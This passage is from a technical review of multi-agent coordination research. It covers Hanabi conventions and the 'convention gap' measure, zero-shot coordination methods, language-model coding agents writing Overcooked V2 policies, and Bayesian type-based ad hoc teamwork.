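Hayler and colleagues used a smaller version of Hanabi with three colours, three numbers, three hint tokens and one life. In one game between Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.2, the yellow 1 was already on the table. GPT-5.2 held another yellow 1, which was now useless, and a playable red 1. It knew from an earlier hint that the yellow card was a 1, but it didn't know the card's colour.

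Gemini 3 Pro hinted "1" to get its partner, GPT-5.2, to play the red 1. The hint also pointed to the yellow 1, which was not playable. Gemini 3 Pro reasoned that the hint gave new information only about the red 1, so its partner would know to play that card. GPT-5.2 instead assumed that a cooperative partner would not hint useless cards, and concluded that both cards were playable. It played the yellow 1 because that card had the older hint, and the team lost its only life and scored zero.

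GPT-5.2 assumed the Good Touch Principle, a convention experienced human players use, under which players give hints only about cards that the team will eventually play. Gemini 3 Pro's hint broke this convention. A hint of "red" would have pointed only to the useful card, but a partner that took it literally would not have known that the card was a 1, so the better hint depended on how the partner read hints. Hayler and colleagues found that most failures in this version of Hanabi came from similar mismatches. Their instruction did not improve the models' scores here.

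### How far players read beyond the literal hint

A low cross-play score suggests that agents have incompatible conventions, but it doesn't identify them. Fukushima, Xiong and Moradi Pari (2026), in *The Convention Gap*, measure how much better players do than the literal content of the hints would predict. For each card that someone plays in Hanabi, they calculate the probability that it will fail, given only the hints and the cards in view. The convention gap is the average of these probabilities minus the actual failure rate:

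gap = (1/*N*) Σ *p̂ᵢ* − (1/*N*) Σ *yᵢ*.

Here *N* is the number of plays, *p̂ᵢ* is the literal failure probability of play *i*, and *yᵢ* is 1 if the play failed and 0 if it succeeded.

In their worked example, hints have established that a card is red or blue and has a number from 2 to 5. The red stack is at 1 and the blue stack at 3, so the card is playable only if it is the red 2 or the blue 4. Eight unseen cards fit the hints, including one red 2 and two blue 4s, so the literal failure probability is 5/8, or 62.5%. If players failed on only 10% of such plays, the gap would be 52.5 percentage points.

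Fukushima and colleagues prove that the gap approaches zero over many games if the shuffle is fair, the player uses only what the game has revealed, and the partner's choices convey nothing beyond their literal content. If the first two conditions hold, a nonzero gap means that the partner's choices conveyed something more. It doesn't prove that the players shared a convention, because a partner that tends to hint playable cards can create a positive gap without any agreement.

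The main data came from 425 games between people on a public website, 2,035 games between people and three AI agents, and 4,900 simulated games between agents that followed fixed rules. Fukushima and colleagues also tested five levels of agents trained by off-belief learning. In this method, the first level learns to take past actions almost literally, and each later level learns to interpret them as if the level below had chosen them.

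| Player and partner | Predicted failure rate | Actual failure rate | Gap in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person with person | 31.4% | 5.3% | +26.2 |
| Person with AI, all three agents | 39.1% | 22.7% | +16.4 |
| Person with the agent Full | 38.5% | 14.4% | +24.1 |
| Person with the agent Intentional | 37.9% | 17.6% | +20.2 |
| Person with the agent Outer | 40.6% | 34.4% | +6.2 |
| Rule-based agents together | 8.0% | 8.6% | −0.6 |
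| Off-belief learning, level 1 with itself | 7.8% | 6.3% | +1.6 |
| Off-belief learning, level 5 with itself | 24.1% | 2.4% | +21.7 |

Full and Intentional chose hints to prompt particular actions from the person, while Outer chose hints to supply missing information. People took similar literal risks with all three but failed much more often with Outer. This pattern also held within individuals. All 22 people who had played at least three games with both Full and Outer had a larger gap between literal risk and failure rate with Full.

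The results for cards that no hint had pointed to are closer to direct evidence of misreading. When people played these cards with human partners, the predicted failure rate was 68.5%, but only 22.3% failed. With AI partners, the predicted rate was 72.2%, and 84.3% failed. We would expect this if people read a meaning into their AI partners' moves that wasn't there. But the gap alone doesn't show why a play failed, and the two groups came from different studies.

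A gap near zero can also be misleading. The rule-based agents mostly played cards that were certain to succeed, which left no room for a gap. When a level-1 agent played with a level-5 partner, its overall gap was about zero, but its gap on cards without hints was −19.5 points. Small positive gaps on its other plays cancelled this out.

### Which conventions people and agents share

*What and Where in Identifying and Quantifying Conventions* (Fukushima and Puphal, 2026) uses the same measure to look for particular conventions. It found that level-5 agents treat a colour hint largely as an instruction to play the card. Four in ten of these agents' plays were cards their partner had just hinted by colour. A colour hint doesn't reveal the card's number, so 41.1% of these plays were predicted to fail, but only 0.8% did. The gap was about 40 percentage points, compared with 41 for people.

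To test whether the agents depended on this convention, Fukushima and Puphal stopped them from playing a card immediately after a colour hint. The average score fell from 24.1 to 22.1, and the agents made many of the blocked plays a turn later. When the agents were never allowed to play a card they knew only by colour, their score fell by 5.8 points.

People also used a convention that the agents had barely learned. In a "finesse", a player hints at one card to get the partner to play another, which the convention identifies by its position in the hand. Fukushima and Puphal examined 193 plays in which a person played a card that had received no hints, right after a colour hint about another card. The predicted failure rate for these plays was 69.6%, but only 5.7% failed. Plays that followed a colour hint about another card made up 2.64% of human plays but only 0.28% of level-5 agents' plays.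 A level-5 agent that received a finesse from a human partner might well play the wrong card, though the study did not test such pairs.

A second collection of 1,858 human games showed a similar overall gap of 27.6 points and almost the same pattern across situations. Both collections came from a website whose community publishes and teaches a system of conventions, so the results describe players who have learned that system. Casual players may rely on conventions much less.

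### A rescue team with two legends

*Probabilistic Modeling of Human Teams to Infer False Beliefs* (Soares, Pyarelal and Barnard, 2023) studied human teams whose members had received different conventions. Teams of three had 15 minutes to find and treat victims in a collapsed office building in Minecraft. They could leave numbered markers near doors to tell each other what was inside. Two players received a legend in which marker 1 meant "no victim here" and marker 2 meant "regular victim here". The third player's legend swapped these two meanings. Marker 3 meant a critically injured victim in both legends. Nobody told the team that the legends might differ.

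The player with the swapped legend could therefore search a room that a teammate had marked as empty and skip one that contained a victim. That player's markers could also mislead the other two.

Soares and colleagues built a probabilistic model to infer which player had the swapped legend from the markers each player placed and the victims that had recently appeared on that player's screen. Suppose, for illustration, that players follow their own legend 80% of the time. If a player places marker 1 beside a victim, the probability that this player has the swapped legend rises from one third to two thirds by Bayes' rule. The actual model also allowed for the possibility that the whole team had adopted one of the legends, since the players could talk to each other.

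The model identified the right player in 65% of 52 missions, compared with 33% by chance. In another 12 missions, its accuracy was 41% and human observers scored 33%, but that is too few missions for a reliable comparison. The model performed poorly when players rarely used markers or gave them new meanings. One player used marker 2 for rooms with rubble to clear, and because there were no victims nearby, this use looked like a sign of the swapped legend.

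Soares and colleagues did not report how the mismatch affected the teams' scores. Every team had one player with the swapped legend, so they had no teams with matching legends to compare. The experiment shows that an observer can sometimes tell from behaviour that teammates are using different conventions, but it does not measure how many victims a team misses as a result.

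## Training agents to coordinate with unfamiliar partners

Zero-shot coordination is coordination with a partner the agent has never met. Researchers try to train agents for it without the private conventions that self-play produces. The main methods relabel the game during training, keep the agents' choices random for longer, limit what an agent infers from past moves, or have the agent practise with varied partners instead of copies of itself. Programs written by language models have recently outperformed these methods on two of the harder tests.

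### Other-Play and the ten levers

Hu and colleagues introduced the lever game to explain a method called Other-Play, which uses the symmetries of a game. A symmetry is a relabelling that leaves the rules and payoffs unchanged. Swapping two of the levers worth 1 point is a symmetry, but swapping one of them with the lever worth 0.9 is not. Self-play maximises J(π¹, π²). Other-Play instead maximises

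E[J(π¹, φ(π²))],

where φ is a random symmetry and φ(π²) is the partner's policy with its labels changed to match. In practice, each agent gets its own random relabelling at the start of every training game and otherwise learns as in self-play.

Suppose the agents have settled on the third lever. After relabelling, the partner's "third lever" could be any of the nine worth 1 point, so the agents match one time in nine and average 0.11. The lever worth 0.9 has no equivalent to swap with, so agents that choose it always match. If each agent chooses it with probability *q* and otherwise picks one of the nine, their average is

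0.9*q*² + (1 − *q*)²/9,

which is highest when *q* is 1. The agents would make the same choice if the distinct lever paid only 0.12, because that still beats one ninth.

In Hanabi, the symmetries are the 120 ways of rearranging the five colours. An agent can't use "red" to mean "discard your first card" if its partner may see red as blue. In the original experiments, Other-Play raised the average cross-play score from 2.52 to 15.32. Agents that also practised predicting which of their cards were playable averaged 22.07 with Other-Play and 17.65 without it. The board game club members averaged 15.75 with an Other-Play agent and lost all their lives in 45% of games. With the self-play agent, they averaged 9.15 and lost all their lives in 85% of games. These averages include the points a team had when it lost its last life, so they would be lower under the standard rules.

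Other-Play needs a list of the game's symmetries, and it doesn't remove conventions that treat every label alike. One agent trained this way used a hint of any colour to mean "play your fifth card", a rule that stays the same when the colours are rearranged.

It can also leave a tie between incompatible policies. *A New Formalism, Method and Open Issues for Zero-Shot Coordination* (Treutlein, Dennis and colleagues, 2021) shows this with another lever game. Two players choose between two levers, see each other's choice, and choose again. In each round they gain 1 point if they match and lose 1 if they don't. Without shared labels, they have to choose at random in the first round. If they match, they can match again if both repeat their choice or both switch. Either rule averages 0.5 points over the game, and relabelling the levers does not turn one rule into the other. But if one player repeats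 and the other switches, they average −0.5.

Treutlein and colleagues fixed this with a shared tie-break. Each developer trains several agents and keeps the one that scores highest on a function all the developers use. This works, but the function is arbitrary, so the developers have agreed on a convention in advance. Treutlein and colleagues therefore proposed a stricter test, in which developers may share the general idea of a method but not their code, settings or random starting points.

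### Keeping choices random during training

Entropy regularisation needs no list of symmetries. Entropy measures how evenly a policy spreads its probability over the available actions. Training maximises

J(π) + αH(π),

where H is the policy's entropy and α sets the size of the bonus. If two actions are equivalent, the bonus discourages the agent from favouring either. After training, the agent drops the randomness and takes the action it rates most probable.

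*High entropy leads to symmetry-equivariant policies in Dec-POMDPs* (2025) reports that a much larger entropy bonus than usual can greatly improve cross-play, where agents from separate training runs are paired together. It also gives examples in which this approach fails to find the best policy among those that treat equivalent actions alike.

For example, in the lever game, a strong bonus keeps both agents choosing almost at random from the ten levers. With such a partner, a lever worth 1 point earns about 0.1 on average and the distinct lever about 0.09. Each agent therefore slightly prefers the nine equivalent levers, and once the randomness is gone it picks one of them. Two such agents from separate runs again average 0.11 points.

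### Reading past moves as if someone else had made them

Off-belief learning limits what an agent infers from its partner's past actions. Hu, Lerer and colleagues (2021), in *Off-Belief Learning*, begin with a fixed reference policy π₀, usually one that moves at random. The agent interprets every past move as if π₀ had produced it, but expects both players to follow the new policy π₁ from now on. The value of action *a* after history τ is

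Q(*a* | τ) = E[reward from taking *a* and then following π₁],

where E averages over the possible hidden states, weighted by how likely each would be if π₀ had made all the earlier moves.

Suppose an agent playing Hanabi holds a card that has a 0.3 probability of being playable, and its partner hints that the card is green. If the agent interprets the hint as a random player's move, it learns the colour but leaves the probability at 0.3, because a random player would be just as likely to give the hint whether or not the card was playable.

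The resulting agent, called level 1, can serve as the reference for a level-2 agent. Level-1 agents give hints that help, so a hint now carries more information. If they would give this hint 60% of the time when the card is playable and 20% of the time when it isn't, the level-2 agent raises its probability that the card is playable from 0.3 to 0.18 / (0.18 + 0.14), or about 0.56.

Training repeats three steps for each level:

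1. Agents following the reference policy play many games, and a network learns to guess a player's hidden cards from the history of each game.
2. The new agent practises. To evaluate an action, the training program replaces the real hidden cards with a guess from this network and simulates what would happen next.
3. The trained agent becomes the reference policy for the next level.

Unlike an agent trained with a random partner, an agent trained this way still expects its partner to cooperate in future. In the game with the cat and the dog, level-1 agents gave up points to remove the wall and scored 5, while agents trained with a random partner ended the game for 1 point.

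Hu and colleagues proved that a given reference policy leads to only one new policy, apart from a setting that controls how random its choices are. The proof works backwards from the last move, where the reference policy fixes the agent's beliefs and therefore the value of each action. Those values determine the values at the move before, and so on to the start. In the original Hanabi tests, level-4 agents averaged 24.10 points with copies of themselves and 23.76 with agents from other training runs. They averaged 16.76 with a bot trained to imitate human players, about twice the 8.55 that Other-Play agents averaged with it.

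The proof assumes that players take turns. When both choose a lever at once, there are no past moves to reinterpret, and the method is the same as self-play. Designers can put simultaneous moves in an order and hide the first from the second player. This makes the policy unique, but the players do badly in the lever game. The second player assumes that the first chose at random, so it slightly prefers the nine levers worth 1 point and picks among them evenly. The first player does the same, and they score 0.11 on average.

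In practice, separate runs also diverged at higher levels in the cat and dog game, because some situations came up too rarely for the agents to learn them reliably. The agents can't work out a new convention with a partner during a game, because how they interpret past moves is fixed in advance.

### Practising with many partners

Developers can also expose the agent to many conventions. *Collaborating with Humans without Human Data* (Strouse, 2021) does this with a method called Fictitious Co-Play. The developers first train several agents separately by self-play, saving copies at different stages. Early copies play worse than later ones, so the partners vary in skill as well as convention. The developers then freeze the copies and train a new agent to maximise its average score with the whole population.

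Strouse tested the method in a simulator based on Overcooked, a video game in which cooks prepare and deliver dishes in a shared kitchen. When paired with unfamiliar agents and people, agents trained with the method scored significantly higher than agents trained by self-play. They also outscored agents trained with a model of human play, and people preferred them as partners.

The agent can learn only from the partners it meets. In the lever game, self-play agents never choose the lever worth 0.9, so an agent that chooses it in training never matches its partner and gets no reward. Choosing any of the other nine gives an average reward of one ninth. Treutlein and colleagues point out that the best response is to pick at random among those nine, even though all the agents would do better if they chose the 0.9 lever. Training with more self-play agents doesn't change this.

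It is equally hard to know whether a training population includes partners like the people or programs an agent will later meet. Using different training methods and network designs makes the partners more varied, but they may still lack a convention that is common among people.

### Cooks that can't all see the recipe

Overcooked V2 makes the kitchen a harder test of coordination. The cooks see only part of the kitchen, the requested recipe changes at random, and some cooks can't see it. A correct delivery earns 20 points and a wrong one loses 20. The six standard layouts pose three kinds of problem:

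- In Demo Cook, an informed cook can show which dish to make by putting the first ingredient in a shared pot.
- In Grounded Coordination, a button displays the recipe at a cost of 5 points.
- In Test-Time, the cooks have to establish the meaning of a signal as they play, using the results of their deliveries.

Chirra, Nakahashi and colleagues (2026), in *Coding Agents Are Zero-Shot Coordinators*, had language models write policies for these kitchens as computer programs. Each model worked as a coding agent, with tools for editing and running code. It was given the rules and had up to two hours to write a program that would do well with independently written partners. It could test the program only in self-play, and had no access to the internet or to programs from other runs. At the end it chose the version it predicted would work best with unfamiliar partners. The program then played without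 further help from the model.

The next table gives the average score with the same policy in both roles, followed by the average across separate runs of the same method.

| Layout | Plain self-play | Other-Play | Fictitious Co-Play | GPT-6 Astra | Claude Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Demo Cook Simple | 172 / 36 | 149 / 47 | 22 / 1 | 198 / 191 | 200 / 196 |
| Demo Cook Wide | 195 / 40 | 162 / 62 | 45 / 13 | 213 / 211 | 212 / 203 |
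| Grounded Coordination Simple | 154 / −55 | 122 / 4 | 64 / 46 | 138 / 137 | 134 / 134 |
| Grounded Coordination Ring | 164 / −12 | 121 / −9 | 86 / 6 | 152 / 150 | 158 / 130 |
| Test-Time Simple | 145 / −81 | 121 / −3 | 35 / 6 | 161 / 155 | 174 / 172 |
| Test-Time Wide | 194 / −30 | 175 / −11 | 95 / 23 | 214 / 177 | 231 / 218 |

On Demo Cook Simple, agents trained with plain self-play lose almost four fifths of their score when their partner comes from another run, while Claude Fable 5.1's programs lose 2%. In the Grounded Coordination kitchens, the programs score a little less than the self-play agents when paired with copies of themselves, but far more with partners from other runs.

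Some of the programs succeed because they can recover from a misreading. In one that Claude Fable 5.1 wrote for Test-Time Simple, the informed cook signals a recipe by placing markers on counters. If its partner leaves the pot empty for 20 steps or adds the wrong ingredient, the cook tries a different pattern, up to four times a game. In one of GPT-6 Astra's programs, the uninformed cook treats a new signal as a correction if it appears while food is already in the pot. It then revises what it thinks the signals mean. (The next section covers the wider problem of inferring how a partner behaves.)

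Programs written by different models also worked together, which matters because separate runs of one model share all its training. These mixed pairs scored higher than the older methods did across runs, and the best pair was GPT-6 Astra with Claude Fable 5.1. But some pairs scored noticeably lower than either program did with a copy of itself.

The results were similar in Yokai, a cooperative card game in which players look at face-down cards and move them into matching groups. With nine cards, Other-Play agents averaged 6.6 when paired with copies of themselves and 4.8 when paired with agents from other runs, while GPT-6 Astra's programs averaged 7.5 and 7.3. In a harder version with imperfect memory, standard Other-Play scored zero. Claude Fable 5.1 averaged 6.9 across runs in that version, compared with 5.7 for pairs of people, though the human figure comes from only 25 games.

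The models' training data may have included descriptions of these tests. When asked to name the six kitchens, Claude Fable 5.1 named them all and GPT-6 Astra named none. Chirra and colleagues therefore designed two new layouts. When partners came from different runs, plain self-play scores fell from 90 to 31 on one layout and from 80 to 36 on the other. Scores for Claude Fable 5.1's programs fell only from 76 to 64 and from 80 to 75. Memorised solutions can't explain these smaller drops, although general knowledge shared by the models may still help their programs agree.

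### A convention in writing

Training methods that avoid arbitrary conventions help little with partners who already use them. Many experienced Hanabi players follow a published system called the H-group conventions. Chirra and colleagues gave their models a written description of the system's first level, with worked examples, and paired them with the Will-Hanabi bot, which follows the same rules. They also tested the models with bots trained on records of human games.

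| Agents | With copies | Across runs | With bots trained on human games | With the Will-Hanabi bot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain self-play | 24.53 | 15.63 | 13.60 | 3.96 |
| Entropy regularisation | 24.48 | 24.43 | 11.64 | 4.41 |
| Off-belief learning, level 4 | 24.12 | 23.76 | 19.70 | 5.19 |
| Claude Fable 5.1, no description | 20.55 | 19.50 | 19.34 | 14.87 |
| Claude Fable 5.1, with description | 21.81 | 20.80 | 18.17 | 20.25 |
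| Network guided by Fable's programs | 24.31 | 23.98 | 20.98 | 21.69 |

The description raised Claude Fable 5.1's score with the Will-Hanabi bot from 14.87 to 20.25, close to the 21.05 the bot scores with itself. The model could already answer questions about the system well, earning 86% of the points, which may be why it did so much better than the older methods even without the description. The description did not raise its score with the bots trained on human games.

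The description also changed specific moves. In three-player games, GPT-6 Astra's programs almost never attempted a finesse without the description, but with it they started one in 43% of suitable situations and completed it in 32%. Weaker models could not always turn the rules into working code. GPT-5.6 Luna's self-play average fell from 13.82 to 1.54 when it received the description.

The programs scored lower than the trained networks when each was paired with copies of itself, perhaps because it is hard to write code that keeps track of everything a long game has revealed. The method in the last row of the table combines the two approaches by training a network through self-play and penalizing it for giving low probability to the action that one of the programs would choose. The network learns the conventions written into the program and picks up the finer points from experience.

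### Newer models or a chance to revise

These results look very different from those of Hayler and colleagues, whose language models often failed to coordinate in much simpler games. Chirra and colleagues used newer models and let them test and revise their programs, whereas Hayler and colleagues' models wrote theirs in a single attempt without testing.

To tell these explanations apart, Chirra and colleagues compared three stages of work by the same models. The table shows average scores across runs on Demo Cook Simple.

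| Model | Single answer, no tools | First version written with tools | After testing and revision |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 55.6 | 8.6 | 85.1 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 87.8 | 104.6 | 173.9 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 151.4 | 148.0 | 190.8 |

Across three models and ten tasks, the revised program beat the first version in all 30 comparisons and the single answer in 25. The first version beat the single answer in only eight, so coding tools did not help much until the models could use the test results. Each comparison uses the same model, which isolates the effect of testing and revision, although revising also gives the model more time to work.

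Even with a single answer, GPT-6 Astra beat the strongest older training method on nine of the ten tasks, which suggests that the model matters too. But this result does not isolate the effect of newer models, because the models in the table differ in many respects and Chirra and colleagues did not test GPT-5.2, one of the main models in the earlier study, on these tasks. Newer models were also not reliably better in Hayler and colleagues' game with the cat and the dog.

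The instructions also mattered. When Chirra and colleagues asked for the highest self-play score instead, the more capable models' agents scored higher with copies of themselves but lost more points when paired with agents from other runs. Better programming skill can also help a model write conventions that only copies of the same agent share.

### From separate runs to real strangers

Most of this evidence comes from pairing separate runs of the same method. Real developers would also write their own code and choose their own settings, as in the stricter test that Treutlein and colleagues proposed. In *Is Inter-Seed Cross-Play Enough?*, Wolski, Hoernle and colleagues (2026) tested whether these differences matter for Other-Play in Yokai. They varied the network, the learning schedule and other details to make 22 versions of the method, and trained eight agents with each.

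Pairs trained with the same version averaged 4.89, and pairs trained with different versions averaged 4.85. The 95% confidence intervals overlap, so there is no sign that differences between versions caused extra failures. This supports using separate runs in place of separate implementations, which take more work. But one team produced all the versions, and it discarded 11 of the 22 because their agents scored too low in self-play. The study also covers only one method and one game, and Wolski and colleagues leave open whether the result extends to others.

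Partners that use the same method are not really strangers, because agents from separate runs can agree closely on a way of playing that nobody else uses. In the Hanabi results, agents trained with entropy regularisation averaged 24.43 when paired across runs, the highest figure in the table, but only 11.64 with bots trained on human games. Plain self-play agents did much worse across runs but slightly better with those bots. Claude Fable 5.1's programs scored only 19.50 across runs but 19.34 with the bots.

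Chirra and colleagues therefore call good cross-play between runs necessary but not sufficient. A method that fails this test is unlikely to work with strangers, but one that passes still has to be tested with them. The bots are closer to real partners than agents from another run are, but the study included no human players.

### High scores without teamwork

A good score with a real person can also be misleading if one member of the team could have done the job alone. Biswas, Palod and colleagues (2026) examined this in *Who is Helping Whom?*, using the original Overcooked and four kinds of agent trained on populations of partners, including Fictitious Co-Play. They counted how often one player's action enabled a useful action by the other, such as when one put an onion on a counter and the other picked it up and cooked it. They did not count passing an onion back and forth.

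The experiments used two kitchens. In Forced Coordination, neither player can make soup without the other. In Counter Circuit, either can make soup alone, though passing onions across the middle is faster. In a study with 36 students, five of whom took part in a pilot, the team's score correlated strongly with this measure of cooperation in Forced Coordination (0.81) but only weakly in Counter Circuit (0.19).

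The agents often ignored the students' attempts to work together. In Counter Circuit, they ignored 70 to 98% of these attempts, depending on the training method, compared with 37 to 41% in Forced Coordination. When a scripted partner kept putting onions on the counter for them, two of the four kinds of agent never used one. Scores alone would not reveal such differences in cooperation. Two methods both scored 120 in Counter Circuit when their agents played with copies of themselves, but one averaged 10.2 useful exchanges and the other 1.8.

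An agent that leaves an onion on the counter hasn't necessarily misread its partner, because fetching another may be just as good at that moment. Biswas and colleagues also rewarded useful exchanges during training. The agents cooperated more, but their task scores stayed about the same.

Overcooked V2 reduces this problem, because a cook that can't see the recipe usually needs information from its partner, but doesn't eliminate it. In one of GPT-6 Astra's programs for Grounded Coordination Ring, a cook that hasn't learned the recipe from its partner goes to a button and displays it. This protects the team when a signal fails, but also lets the team score well without the signal getting through.

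## Wrong models of a teammate's strategy, skill and reasoning

An agent can also adapt to an unfamiliar partner by learning how that partner behaves while they work together. Researchers call this problem ad hoc teamwork, and *Learning When to Cooperate Under Heterogeneous Goals* (2026) describes it as collaborating with new teammates without prior coordination or communication. Many methods start from a list of types. A type is a complete hypothesis about how another agent behaves, so it reveals much more than the agent's current plan does, because it predicts the agent's next action in any situation, including new ones.

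Types can be simple. In *RecBayes* (2025), an agent must identify which of three strategies a team is using. In one, each member heads for the closest target and ignores obstacles. In another, each member goes for the most valuable target and steers around its teammates.

### How the type-based method works

Albrecht, Crandall and Ramamoorthy (2015), in *Belief and Truth in Hypothesised Behaviours*, analyse a general version of the method:

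1. The agent starts with a list of types and a prior probability for each.
2. Whenever the teammate acts, the agent updates these probabilities by Bayes' rule.
3. The agent works out what each of its own possible actions would earn against each type, looking several moves ahead. It averages the results using the current probabilities and takes the best action.

The standard formula for the second step multiplies the evidence from all the teammate's actions so far:

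P(θ | H) = P(θ) Π π(*aₜ* | *Hₜ*, θ) / Σ P(θ′) Π π(*aₜ* | *Hₜ*, θ′).

Here θ is a type, H is the whole history and P(θ) is the prior. The term π(*aₜ* | *Hₜ*, θ) is the probability, under type θ, of the action the teammate took at step *t*, and the sum runs over all the types on the list. The result is the posterior.

An agent that plans ahead can also choose an action so that it can tell from the teammate's response which of two types the teammate is, but only if both are on its list of possible types.

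### A wrong type with 99% of the probability

Suppose two robots, an agent and its partner, unload goods at two docks and need to be at the same dock in each round. The partner alternates between the docks, starting with the left. The agent considers only two types of partner, both of which choose at random in every round. Type A goes left 60% of the time and type B 90%. The agent starts by giving each type a probability of one half.

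| Partner's moves so far | Probability of these moves under A | Under B | Posterior for A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left | 0.6 | 0.9 | 40% |
| Left, right | 0.24 | 0.09 | 73% |
| Left, right, left, right | 0.058 | 0.0081 | 88% |
| Ten alternating moves | 0.00080 | 0.0000059 | 99.3% |

Every further pair of moves multiplies the odds in favour of A by about 2.7, and after 20 moves the agent assigns A a probability of 99.99%. It therefore goes left in every round. It expects to meet its partner 60% of the time but does so only half the time, whereas an agent that had noticed the pattern would succeed in every round.

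The posterior for A is high because A explains the moves better than B does, even though A would produce ten strictly alternating moves only about 0.16% of the time. Albrecht and colleagues warn that posterior beliefs rank types relative to one another but "are no measure of truth". More data makes the agent more confident but no more accurate, because the true behaviour isn't on its list of types. In economics, *Misspecified learning and evolutionary stability* (2025) calls a model misspecified when it rules out strategies that others could be playing.

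### When beliefs converge to the truth

Albrecht and colleagues prove that this method's predictions of future play become arbitrarily accurate if the teammate keeps to one type, that type is on the list, and the agent starts by giving every type a nonzero probability.

Even then, the agent may never find out which type it is facing. In one of their examples, a teammate cooperates for as long as the agent does. If the agent defects, the teammate starts defecting for good with a probability of 0.1 under one type and 0.5 under the other. After that, both types always defect, so the agent predicts the teammate's actions correctly but no further evidence can show which type it is.

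The product formula fails if the teammate changes type. Suppose the teammate's type is drawn at random each round, and one type always goes left while the other always goes right. Once the teammate has gone both ways, one of the observed moves has probability zero under each type, so both products are zero and the formula gives no answer.

Adding the probabilities instead of multiplying them solves this problem and gives each type its correct share of one half. But if the partner always goes left, a type that always goes left gains 1 each round and a type that picks at random gains 0.5. Their shares settle at two thirds and one third, although the first type is certainly the true one. Albrecht and colleagues guarantee that the sum gives the correct shares only if, on average over time, the types stop acting alike and stop acting at random.

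Both formulas evaluate each teammate separately, so they don't capture how teammates depend on one another. Suppose two partners always take different docks but choose at random who goes where. Each goes left half the time. An agent that evaluates them separately assigns a 25% probability to both going left, which never happens. Albrecht and colleagues propose a third formula that scores whole combinations of types and gets this case right. But with ten types and five teammates, the agent has to track 100,000 combinations instead of 50 separate probabilities.

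### How starting beliefs affect later payoffs

Albrecht and colleagues tested whether the prior still matters once the agent has identified its partner. They used 78 repeated games with two players and two actions each. In 21 of the games, both players preferred the same outcome. The agent's list of ten possible types always included the partner's true type, and they set the priors in ten different ways.

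The agent usually found the true type in fewer than 20 rounds, and often within three to five. But the prior could significantly change its payoffs over games of up to 10,000 rounds, because the prior affects the agent's opening moves and the partner adapts to them. By the time the agent knows its partner's type, the two may have settled into a pattern that the agent could escape only by planning many moves ahead. Planning further ahead did not always help, because it could also reveal differences between types that made the opening moves depend more on the prior.

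The agent consistently earned more than with equal priors when its prior favoured types that would let it earn a lot. When the prior favoured types that would do well themselves, both the partner and the pair as a whole consistently earned more. A prior that favoured a random half of the list had no consistent effect. None of these priors contained information about the partner's actual type, so the gains came from the opening moves they led to. The agent opened as if it had a promising partner, and changed its strategy if the partner turned out otherwise.

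### Finishing a task with the wrong types

An agent can sometimes finish a task even when its list of partner types is wrong. Suppose the agent is again working with the alternating partner, and the task is complete as soon as both robots choose the same dock. The agent's list has one type that always goes right and one that repeats left, right, right. Each type matches the partner's moves only about half the time. But both types go right on the second move, as the partner does, so the agent also chooses right and the robots meet by then at the latest.

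If the list contains only a type that alternates starting with right, the agent goes to the wrong dock in every round, each time expecting to succeed. Albrecht and colleagues call such a list critical. One safeguard is to add a model that learns from the partner's moves, because it will eventually predict the alternation and the agent will then assign it most of the probability.

They also give a condition under which an agent with the wrong types is as likely to finish the task within any given number of steps as an ideal agent that always knows the true types. The condition is that the situations in the task can be grouped so that both agents move between the groups with the same probabilities. Standard software can check this, but it needs the true types as input, so the check can help a designer who knows the likely partners but not an agent in the middle of a task.

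### Testing whether a type fits at all

An agent that doesn't know the true types needs some other way to notice that its best hypothesis is bad. *Are You Doing What I Think You Are Doing?* (Albrecht and Ramamoorthy, 2015) describes a statistical test for this. The test takes one hypothesis at a time, but the agent can test its whole list of types by averaging their predictions into a single hypothesis.

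1. Each time the teammate acts, the agent also draws an action at random from the hypothesis. This builds up an imaginary history next to the real one.
2. The agent scores both histories for how well they fit the hypothesis. One score divides the probability of the chosen action by the probability of the likeliest action. Another compares how often each action occurred with how often the hypothesis predicted it.
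3. It averages the difference between the two histories' scores over time.
4. It draws more imaginary histories, typically 50, to learn how large this difference tends to be when the hypothesis is true, and fits a curve to the results.
5. It rejects the hypothesis if the height of the curve at the observed difference is less than 1% of the curve's peak.

On a normal bell curve, this cut-off lies about three standard deviations from the centre, making it a little stricter than an ordinary test at the 1% level.

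Albrecht and Ramamoorthy first simulated teammates whose action probabilities changed at random from step to step. They ran 1,000 simulations of 10,000 steps each and gave the agent a correct hypothesis in half of them. With most combinations of scores, the test made the right decision in close to 100% of steps. But the score based on frequencies, when used alone, did very badly at rejecting wrong hypotheses, because in the long run these teammates all chose each action about equally often.

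The test was less accurate with teammates that adapted to the agent. It still accepted most correct hypotheses, but was inconsistent at rejecting wrong ones. The agent sees only how the teammate responds to the agent's own moves, and a wrong hypothesis may predict all of those responses correctly. When the agent acted at random, it saw more of its teammate's behaviour and the test became more accurate. The test remained fairly weak for teammates controlled by neural networks, some of which had action probabilities almost identical to those in the hypothesis. Acting at random would also hurt the agent's performance on a real task.

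The result also depends on the scores. Suppose the partner at the docks repeats left, left, right, left, right. It goes left 60% of the time, as type A does. When a type's probabilities stay constant, none of the three scores in the experiments depends on the order of moves, so the test would have no basis for rejecting A. A score that counted changes of dock would expose the pattern, because this partner changes dock 80% of the time and type A would change only 48% of the time.

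A type can be useful without being exactly right. *Learning with Episodic Hypothesis Testing in General Games* (2025) tests only whether a player's belief is within a set distance of the others' true strategies, and keeps the rates of false rejection and false acceptance below a chosen limit.

### Misleading averages within a type

An agent can identify its partner's type correctly and still respond badly, because it learned the wrong response to that type. *Controlling Type Confounding in Ad Hoc Teamwork with Instance-wise Teammate Feedback Rectification* (Xing, Gu and colleagues, 2023) traces this error to the mix of individuals within a type. The paper illustrates the error with data from a medical study of kidney stones, where patients represent teammates and treatments represent ways of working with them.

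| Patients who recovered | Open surgery | Closed surgery |
|---|---|---|
| Small stones | 81 of 87 (93%) | 234 of 270 (87%) |
| Large stones | 192 of 263 (73%) | 55 of 80 (69%) |
| All patients | 273 of 350 (78%) | 289 of 350 (83%) |

Open surgery did better for both small and large kidney stones, but closed surgery looks better overall because three quarters of the open operations were on large stones, which are harder to treat. An agent that treats "kidney stone patient" as one type will learn to prefer the treatment that is worse for both groups. An agent could make the same mistake in a team if it tried one way of working mostly with its easiest partners. More data with the same mix of partners would not correct the mistake.

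Xing and colleagues correct for this by giving each experience a weight:

*w* = P(policy | type) / P(policy | type, individual).

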